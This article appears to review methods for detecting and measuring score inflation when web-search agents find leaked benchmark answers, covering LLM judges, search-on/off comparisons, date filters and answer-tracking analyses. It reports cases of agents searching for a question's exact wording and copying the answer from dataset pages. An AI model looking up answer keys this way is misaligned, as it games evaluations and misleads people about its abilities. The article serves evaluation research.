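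People may also find such cases hard to judge. In one CVE-Bench run, the agent used a secret key that wasn't in its instructions or anything it had retrieved. It apparently remembered the key from its training data, since the vulnerable software is public. Both judges and the human grader assigned a 1 because they couldn't tell whether this was a leak or fair use of public knowledge.

GPT-5.4 also misread the customer-service conversations in Tau2. In one of them, the model labelled "assistant" was playing the customer, and the messages labelled as the user's came from a customer-service agent. In answer to the customer's question, the agent gave the order number and tracking number of a tablet. GPT-5.4 assigned a 3 because it took these to be facts the assistant should have had to look up. Sonnet 4.6 identified the roles correctly and assigned a 0, as did the human grader. The transcripts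 used to develop the judge included no conversations of this kind.

GPT-5.4's explanation for this error includes the fact that the numbers matched the model solution. The judge had been given the correct answer and treated the same information in a message as a leak. Judges of browsing agents could easily make the same error. On BrowseComp, a judge that is given the answer key but isn't told where the agent is allowed to look could mistake finding the right page for a leak.

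Mohl and colleagues' human graders also disagreed with one another about what counted as a violation, and they discussed ambiguous cases until they reached a consensus. They usually gave these cases a 1, while the model judges often graded them higher. So some of the judges' "false alarms" are cases where reasonable people might have agreed with the judge. The human graders may also have missed violations, especially in long transcripts full of code.

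These errors explain much of the gap between the two designs. Wang and colleagues' judge answers a factual question about a text, and everything it needs is in its input. Mohl and colleagues' judge needs information about what the test's designers intended, which the transcript may not contain. Kirgis and colleagues similarly say that classifying shortcuts requires the agent's full instructions and constraints, which are often scattered across the benchmark, the software around the model and the model provider's settings.

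The gap also partly reflects the different tests. An exact copy of an exam question is easier to recognise than a clue in a code repository, and nobody has run both judges on the same transcripts. The comparison also doesn't show that the narrow design is better for every purpose. Wang and colleagues' judge misses failed searches for an answer key, and it would struggle with a dataset whose answers are encrypted, because the page would contain no readable answer to compare.

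An evaluator who needs the broader judge can at least give it the missing context. For a browsing test, the judge's prompt should specify that the agent may search the web, which kinds of sources are off limits, and that the agent is expected to find the correct answer on an ordinary page.

### Combining two judges

Mohl and colleagues tried two ways of combining the grades from GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6. Taking the higher grade favours sensitivity, since either judge can flag a transcript alone. Averaging the grades and rounding down favours precision, though one judge can still be enough to flag a transcript, because a 3 and a 1 average to 2.

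| Judge or rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Higher grade | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Average, rounded down | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

Neither rule helped much. Taking the higher grade caught slightly more violations than GPT-5.4 alone but raised more false alarms. Averaging the grades performed almost the same as Sonnet 4.6 alone and would have required twice as many judge calls. On the 298 earlier transcripts, averaging had raised precision to 0.79, from 0.49 for GPT-5.4 and 0.52 for Sonnet 4.6, without much loss of sensitivity, but most of that advantage disappeared on the new benchmarks.

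The two judges mostly raised false alarms on different transcripts. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 16% of clean transcripts and Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 5%. Using the higher of the two grades wrongly flagged 20%, close to the sum. Their misses overlapped more. People found 32 violations in the 298 earlier transcripts, and 12 of these were missed by both judges. No rule for combining the grades would catch those 12 at the same cut-off.

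Comparing the judges is more useful for deciding what people should read first. The counts from the same 298 transcripts can be divided by whether the judges agreed:

| Judges' verdicts | Transcripts | Real violations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flagged | 16 | 12 | 75% |
| One flagged | 32 | 8 | 25% |
| Neither flagged | 250 | 12 | 5% |

A reviewer with little time should start with the 16 transcripts that both judges flagged, then read the 32 on which they disagreed. However, the 250 transcripts that neither judge flagged contained as many violations as the 16 that both flagged.

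Running the same judge twice adds less information, because the second run mostly repeats the first one's mistakes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, agreement between two runs of GPT-5.4 on these transcripts was 0.74, while its agreement with the human graders was only 0.50. Some verdicts will still change when an evaluator reruns the judge on the same transcripts.

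### When lookups are rare

A judge's precision falls as violations become rarer, and violations were common in Mohl and colleagues' test transcripts. Roughly 15% of the transcripts contained one, a figure inferred from their results, whereas about 1% of MedXpertQA questions had an exposed answer.

If p is the base rate, precision follows from sensitivity and specificity:

precision = (p × sensitivity) ÷ (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

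Suppose an evaluator runs GPT-5.4 as the judge on 10,000 transcripts, 100 of which (1%) contain answer lookup. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the judge flags 70 of the 100. With a specificity of 0.84, it also flags 16% of the 9,900 clean transcripts, which is 1,584. Only 70 of its 1,654 flags (about 4%) are correct. An evaluator who treated the flag rate as the lookup rate would report 16.5% instead of 1%.

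The other judge and the two combinations do only a little better or worse:

| Judge or rule | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70 | 1,584 | 4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 495 | 8% |
| Higher grade | 75 | 1,980 | 4% |
| Average, rounded down | 39 | 396 | 9% |

The judge is still of some use at this base rate. About one in 24 of the transcripts GPT-5.4 flags contains a lookup, compared with one in 100 of all transcripts. But a person has to read the flagged transcripts, and GPT-5.4 misses 30 of the 100 lookups.

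Improving the judge's sensitivity would hardly change its precision. If it caught all 100 lookups but still flagged 16% of clean transcripts, about 6% of its flags would be correct. Raising its specificity would help much more. With sensitivity still at 0.70, a specificity of 0.99 would bring precision to 41%, and 0.999 would bring it to 88%.

Asking the judge a narrow question is one way to raise precision. If Wang and colleagues' judge kept its specificity of about 99.8% from MedQA and its 83% sensitivity from Medbullets, it would flag 83 of the 100 lookups and about 16 clean transcripts, for a precision of 84%. This estimate combines results from two tests, and the sensitivity is very uncertain, but the gap between 84% and 4% is far too large for those problems to explain. The estimate also assumes that all 100 lookups fit the narrow definition.

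Another option is to raise the base rate by passing the judge only transcripts that a cheaper scan has flagged, such as those with a suspicious address. Suppose the scan keeps all 100 lookups and removes 70% of the clean transcripts, as Wang and colleagues' address patterns did on MedQA. GPT-5.4 would then raise 475 false flags instead of 1,584, and precision would reach 13%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because the remaining clean transcripts would be full of exam sites and dataset pages, and a judge is most likely to flag those transcripts wrongly. The scan would also have removed any lookup at an unlisted address.

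### Developing and testing a judge

Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure for building judges and simpler scanners, based on the practices of several evaluation groups. NIST, the US standards agency, contributed to it. Their seven steps are general, but an evaluator could apply them to answer lookup like this:

1. Define the purpose. Decide whether the audit should correct a score or find out how an agent behaves.
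2. Prepare the logs. Put the transcripts in a searchable database, set incomplete runs aside and attach the correct answers.
3. Explore them. Read a sample by hand, including correct runs that finished in suspiciously few turns.
4. Refine the question. Turn "did it cheat?" into signs that a reader can point to, such as a page containing the question and its answer.
5. Develop the judge. Write the rubric, try it on a few transcripts, study the mistakes and revise.
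6. Validate it. Compare its verdicts with human labels.
7. Use the results. Rerun affected questions, or analyse how often lookups occur.

The third step, reading transcripts, is useful even though it is tempting to skip. In an example from Dubois and colleagues, they looked for agents that refused to attempt cybersecurity tasks, first by searching for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able". When they read the transcripts, they found that agents refused in many other ways, so they replaced the phrase search with a judge. An evaluator who reads a few dozen browsing transcripts will similarly learn which sites the leaks come from and whether the log contains whole pages or only summaries.

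To validate a judge, Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling cases with each possible verdict, from both passed and failed runs. If the behaviour is rare, they suggest starting with a broad scan, for example for any internet use, and having people label the runs it finds. Ideally, the labellers should not see the judge's verdicts or know what result the researchers expect. Where the decision is subjective, several people should label each case. Wang and colleagues' check on MedQA covered only flagged turns. Mohl and colleagues sampled both flagged and unflagged transcripts, but their graders could see the verdicts.

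Evaluators also need to test the judge on transcripts they didn't use to improve it. Mohl and colleagues froze their prompts before running them on the test set. In Dubois and colleagues' example, the refusal judge labelled 99.0% of cases correctly. The researchers then studied its mistakes, changed a definition, and checked the new version against the same labels. That is a sensible way to improve a rubric, but a fair estimate of the new version's accuracy would need fresh transcripts. Evaluators also shouldn't expect similar accuracy for answer lookup, because a refusal is much easier to recognise from the agent's own messages.

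If real lookups are too rare to test on, evaluators can plant some. Mohl and colleagues gave agents the correct solution in hidden instructions and told them not to reveal it. The agents often did the task honestly, and some failed even with the solution available, so their transcripts contained little for a judge to find. When the instructions led the agent to announce that it knew the answer or to make a forbidden web search, the judges flagged nearly every run, but Mohl and colleagues consider those cases much less realistic. They used the planted runs only for development and left them out of the accuracy figures. That seems wise, because testing a judge only on obvious cases would greatly overstate its accuracy.

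A validation result may not hold for a new judge model. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the whole check whenever the model changes, because two models can respond differently to the same rubric. They also warn that judges sometimes favour output from their own model or similar ones. The studies they cite concern grading in general, not answer lookup, but a company that uses one of its models to audit another should check for this bias. The result may not hold for a new benchmark either, as the Tau2 conversations showed, so an evaluator should label a sample of transcripts from each new benchmark before trusting a judge on it.

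## Comparing scores with and without web access

To measure score inflation, an evaluator needs to know how the agent would have done without the leaked answers. The simplest approach is to run the test with the search tool on and again with it off, and treat the difference in scores as the inflation. This works even on commercial agents whose transcripts aren't available. However, turning off search removes much more than the leaks, so the difference can be far from the actual inflation.

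### What the raw difference contains

A search tool can change an agent's answer in three ways. The agent can find a fact it didn't know and reason from it, which is what the tool is for. It can find the published answer and copy it. It can also find a wrong or irrelevant page and abandon a correct answer.

Suppose an agent gets 60 of 100 questions right without search and 70 with it. It might have gained 12 questions through honest research and 5 through lookup, and lost 7 to bad pages. Or it might have gained 3 through honest research and 10 through lookup, and lost 3 to bad pages. The raw difference is 10 points in both cases, although lookup contributed twice as much in the second.

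Separating these effects requires another score, A_clean, which the agent would get if search worked normally but the leaked answers were out of reach. The raw difference then splits into two parts:

A_on − A_off = (A_on − A_clean) + (A_clean − A_off)

A_on − A_clean is the score inflation. A_clean − A_off is the net value of honest search, which is negative if bad pages made the agent get more questions wrong than good pages helped it get right.

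The earlier formula, f × (A_open − A_closed), calculates the inflation from the exposed questions alone. A_closed is the accuracy on those questions with the leak closed. Evaluators can't observe it in the original runs, so they have to rerun the questions or make an assumption.

The formula gives an upper bound on inflation even without A_closed. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so inflation can't exceed f × A_open, which is the share of all questions that the agent found the answer to and got right. If an agent found the answers to 3% of a test, lookup added at most 3 percentage points, even if search raised the score by more. This bound depends on the detector, because f leaves out any leak the detector misses.

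### Five search conditions

Perplexity lets users of its agents restrict which sites and dates a search can cover. Han and colleagues used these filters to run the same tests under five conditions:

| Condition | What the agent could retrieve | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything | The reference score |
| No search | Nothing | The whole effect of search |
| Hugging Face blocked | Everything except Hugging Face | The contribution of one major host of leaked copies |
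| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face alone | How far that host can raise the score by itself |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated at least one day before the test's release | The contribution of later pages, including copies of the test |

Search raised scores substantially on two of the three tests. Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on these tests only modestly, so most of the gain came from elsewhere on the web. The agents' GPQA scores hardly changed under any condition, presumably because the models could answer most of the same questions correctly without search.

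Han and colleagues regard the Hugging Face-only condition as a stress test that gives an upper bound on leakage from that site. An agent that can search only that site should find more of the leaked copies, but it can also find legitimate technical material or pages that mislead it. The condition therefore has the same problem as the raw difference, on a smaller scale.

### Blocking the source of a leak

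For a more direct measure, Han and colleagues first compared accuracy on the "exposed" questions, those on which their address check had found a Hugging Face copy, with accuracy on the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro scored over 10 points higher on the exposed questions and Sonar Deep Research 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every exposed question right, which was about 7 points better than on the rest, while Sonar Deep Research did only 1.3 points better. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the exposed questions, and sometimes slightly worse.

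The GPQA result could mean that the leaks made no difference, but it could also mean that the exposed questions were harder. An agent that is stuck will probably search more, which gives it more chances to find a copy. In that case, a leak could raise accuracy on hard questions a lot and still only bring it up to the average.

Han and colleagues therefore blocked Hugging Face and compared the agents' accuracy on the same exposed questions with and without the block. Accuracy fell by about 15% (presumably percentage points) when the site was blocked. For Sonar Deep Research, this comparison also showed an effect on GPQA that did not appear in the simple comparison.

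Blocking the site is a much better test because the questions stay the same, but the agent may still find another copy on GitHub or a blog, which would make the leak look less valuable than it was. The agent also loses any legitimate pages on Hugging Face, which would make the leak look more valuable than it was. Each agent had only 80 to 86 exposed questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so a fall of 15 points is about 12 or 13 answers, and some of those would change between two runs under identical conditions.

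The effect on the whole test is much smaller. About 3.4% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam were exposed, so a difference of 15 to 20 points on those questions changes the overall score by 0.5 to 0.7 points, or 13 to 17 questions out of 2,500. The workshop abstract by Han and colleagues mentions a difference of up to 20% on this test, but that figure applies only to the exposed questions.

Han and colleagues give the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini as an example of a close result on this test. An inflation of 0.5 to 0.7 points would not have reversed that lead, but it could reverse a smaller one. The estimate covers only the Hugging Face copies that their check could recognise, so leaks elsewhere would add to the inflation.

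### Why a date filter is weak evidence

A test's answers can't leak before the test exists, so restricting the search to pages older than the test should remove every leaked copy. With this date cutoff, the agents scored lower on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA than they did with the default search. The drop was particularly visible for Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam. The agents still scored much higher than they did without search.

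This drop would measure the effect of later pages if the filter worked perfectly. But Perplexity's filter relies on the dates in each page's metadata, and pages without them may get through. The company also told Han and colleagues that results could be incomplete on both sides of the cutoff. Later pages that get through make the drop too small, while missing legitimate pages make it too large, and the size of each error is unknown.

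El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how badly such filters can fail. They studied retrospective forecasting, in which a model predicts past events using only pages from before the outcome. For each of 393 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they retrieved about 100 pages with Google's date filter, setting the cutoff at the day the question opened. At least one page directly revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, compared with 55% when they used DuckDuckGo's filter.

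Some of these pages had old publication dates but newer content. One database of missile tests dated from 2017, but its owners updated it through 2023. A 2016 article was itself harmless, but a box of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. A dataset page or code repository could leak a test in the same way if someone created it before the test's release and added the questions later.

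El Lahib and colleagues also compared forecasts made with clean pages and with leaking pages, using 93 yes-or-no questions that had at least one page revealing the answer. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without any pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that leaked the outcome or strong hints of it. Nearly all the apparent benefit of retrieval therefore came from leaks. That won't be true of every test, but without the clean condition the result would have looked like evidence that the model was good at research.

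The 41% figure can't be applied to Han and colleagues' experiment, because they used another company's filter and because the outcome of a news event appears on many more pages than the answer to an exam question.

Filtering by what a page contains works better. *OracleProto* (2026) presents a framework for testing forecasts, which removes results that mention events after the cutoff. It reports that a language model checked 10,000 results that had passed the filter and found later facts in 137 (1.37%). Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no missed leaks in a sample of 1,000 others. If leaks were independent, even this low rate would give a run with 50 such results about an even chance of containing at least one. However, a later fact doesn't necessarily reveal the answer.

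### Search on and off in six medical tests

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research on their six tests with and without search. The last column below shows the share of questions for which their detector found an exposed answer, calculated from their leak counts. Unless the detector missed some leaks, explicit answers can't have inflated the score by more than that share.

| Test | Search off | Search on | Gain (points) | Answer exposed |
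|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.00% | 91.28% | 2.3 | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical) | 91.96% | 94.86% | 2.9 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.15% | 76.17% | 3.0 | 3.0% |
| HLE-149 | 15.44% | 24.83% | 9.4 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.45% | 40.61% | 12.2 | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA | 72.47% | 87.34% | 14.9 | 24.3% |

Search improved scores on every test, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gains to contamination. The possible size of that part varies greatly between tests. On MedXpertQA, explicit leaks account for at most 0.9 points of the 12.2-point gain. Even if the detector missed half the leaks, more than 10 points would have to come from something else, most plausibly honest research. On MedMCQA, leaks could in principle explain the whole gain, even though search raised scores by a similar amount on both tests.

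The estimate for MedMCQA depends heavily on the assumed value of A_closed. The agent got about 95% of the exposed questions right. If it would otherwise have got 72% right, its score on the whole test without search, the inflation is 5.4 points. If it would otherwise have got 90% right, its score with search on questions without a suspicious address, the inflation is only 1.1 points. Both assumptions are crude because neither figure was measured on the exposed questions alone. The agent's accuracy without search on the 507 exposed questions would be a better guide, but Wang and colleagues report results without search only for whole tests.

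### Where "up to 4%" comes from

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that contamination can inflate performance "by up to 4%", and in their introduction they attribute this figure to HLE-149. They don't show how they calculated it. The figure appears to be the agent's accuracy on all 149 questions (24.8%) minus its accuracy on the 77 questions for which no retrieved address matched their patterns (20.8%).

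This treats the 77 unmatched questions as a sample of how the agent would have done on the whole test without contamination. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the groups they compare are equally difficult. Applying the same subtraction to all six tests shows why that is a problem:

| Test | All questions | No address match | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 87.34% | 90.24% | −2.9 |
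| MedQA | 91.28% | 92.78% | −1.5 |
| MMLU (medical) | 94.86% | 94.24% | +0.6 |
| Medbullets | 76.17% | 74.38% | +1.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.61% | 37.64% | +3.0 |
| HLE-149 | 24.83% | 20.78% | +4.1 |

By this method, contamination appears to have lowered the score on MedMCQA, the test with by far the most exposed answers. A much more likely explanation is that the MedMCQA questions with matching addresses were harder, perhaps because the agent searched longer on hard questions and so retrieved more addresses. MedXpertQA has the second-largest apparent inflation, even though the agent found the answers to fewer than 1% of its questions.

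On HLE-149, the agent found explicit answers to only three questions and got all three right. Marking them wrong would lower its score by 2.0 points, from 37 correct answers to 34. If the agent had its usual 15% chance of answering each one correctly without search, the expected loss would be 1.7 points. Explicit leaks therefore can't explain a 4-point inflation unless the detector missed several.

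Wang and colleagues' counts don't support attributing the rest to milder contamination. The agent found the question's context but not the answer for three questions, and it got none of them right. Most of the difference comes from 66 questions that had only a matching address. The agent got 18 of these right (27%), compared with 16 of the 77 unmatched questions (21%). A difference of this size could easily be chance in such small groups, and an address containing the word "quiz" doesn't give the agent the answer.

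### Gemini and other commercial agents

Gemini's 60 leaks on MedQA, described earlier, are a useful contrast. Wang and colleagues also ran two other commercial agents on the same 100 questions:

| Agent | Search on | Search off | Answer exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 99% | 97% | 60% |
| Step Deep Research | 93% | 92% | 9% |
| Valyu | 87% | Not available | 0% |

If Gemini would have scored at least as well with clean search as with no search, its inflation is at most 2 points, down from the earlier limit of 3. The same reasoning gives a limit of 1 point for Step Deep Research. With only 100 questions, differences this small could also be due to chance.

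Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination can alter model rankings. These results don't show a change in ranking, since Gemini is ahead of Step both with and without search. Gemini without search also scored 10 points higher than Valyu did with search, so leaks can't explain that gap. A harder test could produce a different result, because finding the answer helps a model much more when it can't answer the question on its own.

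### When the model already knows the answer

A high score without search may reflect reasoning, general knowledge or memory of the test. Subtracting this score from the score with search does not remove questions that the model memorised in training, since these can raise both scores.

BrowseComp's questions are supposed to require search, but Pang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them without it, compared with an average of 1.5% for several small open-weight models. They point out that a strong model can guess a candidate that fits some of the clues and use search only to check it.

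*LiveBrowseComp* (Fan et al., 2026) tested six models on BrowseComp questions without tools, counting a question as solved if at least one of four attempts was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% this way. Search added 28.5 points for that model and 49.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had solved only 20.4% from memory. Counting the best of four attempts raises scores, so these figures aren't comparable with single-attempt scores.

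Fan and colleagues also traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. For every model they examined, more than half of the queries contained information that came from the model's own reasoning and not from a retrieved page. They suggest this means the agents mainly use search to confirm their guesses. That is plausible, but information that first appears in the reasoning may also be a good inference from several pages, so the share of queries based on memory could be lower than the share they measured.

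Fan and colleagues then wrote 335 new questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Without tools, every model got under 2% right. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The researchers report a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but in their results table it ranges from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0. Among the seven open models, DeepSeek v3.2 ranked last on BrowseComp and second on the new test.

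The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. Human searchers solved 31% of them and 30% of the BrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models score lower on the new questions because they lose their memory advantage.

When agents score lower on a new test than on BrowseComp, the drop could come partly from losing answer lookup as well as memorized answers. BrowseComp's answers have spread across the web, whereas new questions have no leaked copies when they are first used, so moving to a new test removes both advantages at once. Run length doesn't show which one an agent was using. Fan and colleagues found that agents solved many BrowseComp questions in very few turns and that this pattern largely disappeared on the new test, but an auditor would expect short successful runs from either memory or lookup. The transcript is better evidence,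 because a lookup should leave a page containing the answer in it.

New questions also don't stay new. Fan and colleagues released theirs on Hugging Face, so evaluators will have to keep replacing them.

### Replacing the web with a fixed collection

Another approach is to give the agent a fixed set of documents to search instead of the live web. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built such a set for BrowseComp in *BrowseComp-Plus*. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and asked it to find pages supporting every clue. People then checked the evidence, and 830 of the original 1,266 questions remained. Chen and colleagues added pages from related Google searches as distractors, bringing the total to 100,195 documents.

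The collection contains enough evidence to answer the questions. GPT-4.1 got 93.5% right when given all the supporting documents, and people confirmed that the rest were answerable too. With a basic keyword search, the same model got only 14.6% right, so the difficulty is in finding the documents.

A leaked copy of a question could have entered the collection with the distractor pages. But an auditor can search the collection's 100,195 documents once for all the questions and delete any copies so that no later run retrieves them, whereas every run on the live web needs its own audit.

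The score on a fixed collection is a cleaner measure of research ability, but subtracting it from a live-web score doesn't show how much the live web inflated the result. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google Search. On the fixed collection, it scored 55.9% with keyword search and 70.1% with a stronger search model that matches texts by meaning. The live web would seem to have inflated the score by 4 points or deflated it by about 10, depending on which search tool the evaluator chose for the fixed collection.

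Using a fixed set of documents also doesn't stop a model from answering from memory. Without any search, GPT-5 got 26.2% of the questions right and o3 got 19.5%, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 2.4% for Claude Opus 4. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 and o3 on BrowseComp, although broader knowledge and better reasoning could also explain part of the gap.

The collection may be unrealistically easy to search because its builders chose the documents to suit the questions. When they added millions of ordinary web pages, making it nearly 100 times as large, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B with the stronger search model fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. *CORE* (2026) describes two alternatives that start from existing collections. One moves BrowseComp-Plus questions to a web collection of 553 million documents that was built independently of the test, and keeps only the questions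 for which that collection supports every step. The other pairs 232 similar questions with a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 November 2023. That copy is older than BrowseComp, so it can't contain leaked BrowseComp answers. A date filter on the live web is meant to guarantee the same thing but often fails.

Researchers can also remove documents from a fixed collection. Fan and colleagues deleted all the supporting evidence from BrowseComp-Plus, leaving only irrelevant and misleading pages. Six models averaged 26.1% without search and 6.2% with it, again counting the best of four attempts. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

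Part of this fall may come from the instructions. Fan and colleagues told the models without search to make their best guess, while their default prompt for search agents asked for rigorous checking across several sources. Search agents that found no support may therefore have been less willing to guess. Even so, the result shows that an agent can score lower with clean search than without search. If an agent scored 26% without search, 6% with clean search and 30% with leaks, turning search on would appear to add only 4 points, even though leaks had inflated the search score by 24. Real searches are rarely this unhelpful, but the limit of 2 points for Gemini depends on clean search not lowering its score overall.

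### Which comparisons set a limit

Only some of these comparisons put a limit on score inflation:

| Comparison | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed questions answered correctly, as a share of the test | Upper bound | The detector may miss leaks |
| Search on minus search off | Upper bound if clean search does no net harm | That condition is hard to check |
| Exposed questions rerun with the leak blocked | Direct estimate | Other copies remain, and results vary between runs |
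| Exposed against unexposed questions | Suggestive only | One group may be harder |
| Default search against a date cutoff | Suggestive only | The filter admits leaks and removes legitimate pages |
| Old test against new questions | Suggestive only | Memory and leaks disappear together |
| Live web against a fixed collection | Suggestive only | The search tools and documents differ |

An evaluator with full transcripts can combine the upper bound from exposed questions with a rerun that blocks only the leaked pages. The agent keeps its legitimate sources in this rerun, and any remaining copies of those pages will tend to make its estimate of the inflation too low. The true inflation should therefore usually lie between the rerun's estimate and the upper bound, apart from random variation and leaks the detector missed.

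Repeating each exposed question several times, with and without the block, would reduce the random variation. This is practical when leaks are rare, because the evaluator reruns only the exposed questions. For Sonar Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, that would have meant 84 questions instead of 2,500.

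## Testing whether the agent used the answer it saw

Rerunning exposed questions with the leak blocked estimates how much the leaks helped overall, but it doesn't show which runs depended on them. To help identify those runs, researchers have followed the agent's provisional answer through the transcript to see whether it changes after a leak, or planted answers to check whether the agent repeats them.

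### Three runs that reached the answer

Pang and colleagues print excerpts from BrowseComp runs in which the agent retrieved the benchmark's own answer. In one, the agent suspected that its question came from a benchmark, searched for the exact wording and found a dataset record containing the answer. Its final answer matched the record, but it had found the same answer in independent sources earlier in the run, so the lookup may not have affected its final answer.

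In another run, the agent opened a Hugging Face dataset entry because it expected to find the answer there, then wrote in its reasoning that the entry "directly gives the answer". Transcripts rarely contain stronger evidence that an agent used an answer it saw. A third agent found a GitHub issue correcting the spelling of the benchmark's answer and repeated the correction in its reasoning. The scorer still marked its final answer wrong, and the excerpt doesn't show why.

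Comparing the final answer with the leaked one wouldn't be enough to tell whether the agent used the leak. The two can match even when the agent didn't need the leak, and an agent that looked up the answer can still submit one that the scorer rejects.

### Following the provisional answer

The first of these runs looks different from the second mainly because of the order of events, which a transcript preserves. Wang and colleagues used this order to measure the effect of leaks on Tongyi Deep Research. For every turn in which the agent retrieved a leaked answer, they compared the provisional answer it gave in that turn, before it saw the page, with the one it gave in the next turn:

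| Test | Turns with an answer leak | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 39 | 8% | 90% |
| MMLU (medical) | 56 | 18% | 82% |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19% | 79% |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% |
| HLE-149 | 5 | 20% | 100% |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0% | 80% |

Accuracy rose steeply on every test, although the last two rows rest on only 5 and 10 turns.

The size of the jump is misleading, though. Tongyi gets 89% of MedQA questions right without searching, so it would be unlikely to get only 8% of the exposed ones right without the leak. Wang and colleagues count a turn as wrong if the agent gave no provisional answer, and an agent in the middle of a search often hasn't given one. Most of the "wrong" turns before a leak therefore probably had no answer.

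The jump is still good evidence that the leak affected the run, because the agent tended to commit to the right answer immediately after seeing it. It is much weaker evidence that the leak replaced a wrong answer with a right one. To show that, an auditor would have to count turns with a wrong answer separately from turns with no answer, and Wang and colleagues don't report the separate counts.

After a match on the address alone, accuracy fell on all six tests, for example from 48% to 31% on MedQA and from 28% to 17% on MedMCQA. The agent probably spent its next turn opening a page and didn't repeat its provisional answer, and Wang and colleagues' rule again counts a missing answer as wrong. Seeing a suspicious address in a list of results is unlikely to have made the agent worse at answering medical questions.

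Pages that contain the question but not its answer make a better comparison, because the agent has opened a page in both cases. After those pages, accuracy rose from 5% to 23% on MedQA, from 19% to 48% on the MMLU questions and from 14% to 26% on MedMCQA. These rises of 11 to 30 points are much smaller than the 60 to 82 points after an answer leak on the same tests, which suggests that the answer itself caused much of the larger rise. The comparison is imperfect because the questions may differ in difficulty.

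On MedXpertQA, the agent was right in the next turn only 48% of the time, perhaps because shuffled answer options delayed the switch. By the end of the run, it had answered 17 of the 23 exposed questions correctly (74%).

### How a leak changes the chance of a correct answer

To look beyond the next turn, Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from medical research called survival analysis. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients go before some event, such as a relapse. Here each turn is a unit of time, and the event is the agent's first correct provisional answer. The model is

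h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + β₃x₃(t))

The hazard h(t) is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer at turn t, given that it hasn't reached one before. h₀(t) is the hazard when no leak has occurred. Each type of leak (address matches, question-only pages and answer leaks) has its own x, which is 0 until that type of leak occurs and 1 from then on. Fitting the model to the runs gives an estimate of each β, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio, the factor by which the corresponding type of leak multiplies the hazard.

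On MedQA, the hazard ratio for answer leaks was 4.21. If an agent had a 5% chance per turn of reaching a correct answer, a leak would raise it to roughly 20%. A higher ratio means that correct answers tend to come sooner, but they would come in roughly a quarter of the time only if the chance stayed the same from turn to turn.

| Test | Address match | Question without answer | Answer leak (95% interval) |
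|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (medical) | 0.45 | 0.78 | 2.21 (1.54 to 3.18) |
| MedMCQA | 0.62 | 0.72 | 2.27 (2.03 to 2.53) |
| MedQA | 0.68 | 0.64 | 4.21 (2.89 to 6.13) |
| MedXpertQA | 0.85 | 2.99 | 2.49 (1.53 to 4.05) |
| HLE-149 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 8.92 (2.46 to 32.35) |
| Medbullets | 0.78 | 1.10 | 2.20 (0.99 to 4.86) |

The ratios for answer leaks range from 2.20 to 8.92. The largest comes from the test with the fewest leaks, and its interval is so wide that the real value could be under 3 or over 30. The interval for Medbullets just includes 1, which would mean no effect. MedMCQA has by far the most data and a ratio of 2.27, so the evidence supports a doubling of the chance much better than a ninefold increase.

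These ratios measure association, and leaks don't occur at random. Address matches have a ratio below 1 on five of the six tests, probably because hard questions lead to both more matches and later answers. The same tendency could make the ratios for answer leaks too low. But turns without a provisional answer count as turns without a correct one, so the ratios could be too high if agents often wait until they have opened a useful page to state an answer they already knew.

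### Planting right and wrong answers

Experimenters can avoid these problems by choosing which runs get the answer. Luo and Peng did this in AcquaBench, an audit built on HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agent searches a small local collection of passages instead of the live web. It attempts each question under three conditions: CLEAN (no added answer), GOLD (a source states the right answer) and SHAM (a matched source states a wrong one). The model, interface and scoring rule stay the same.

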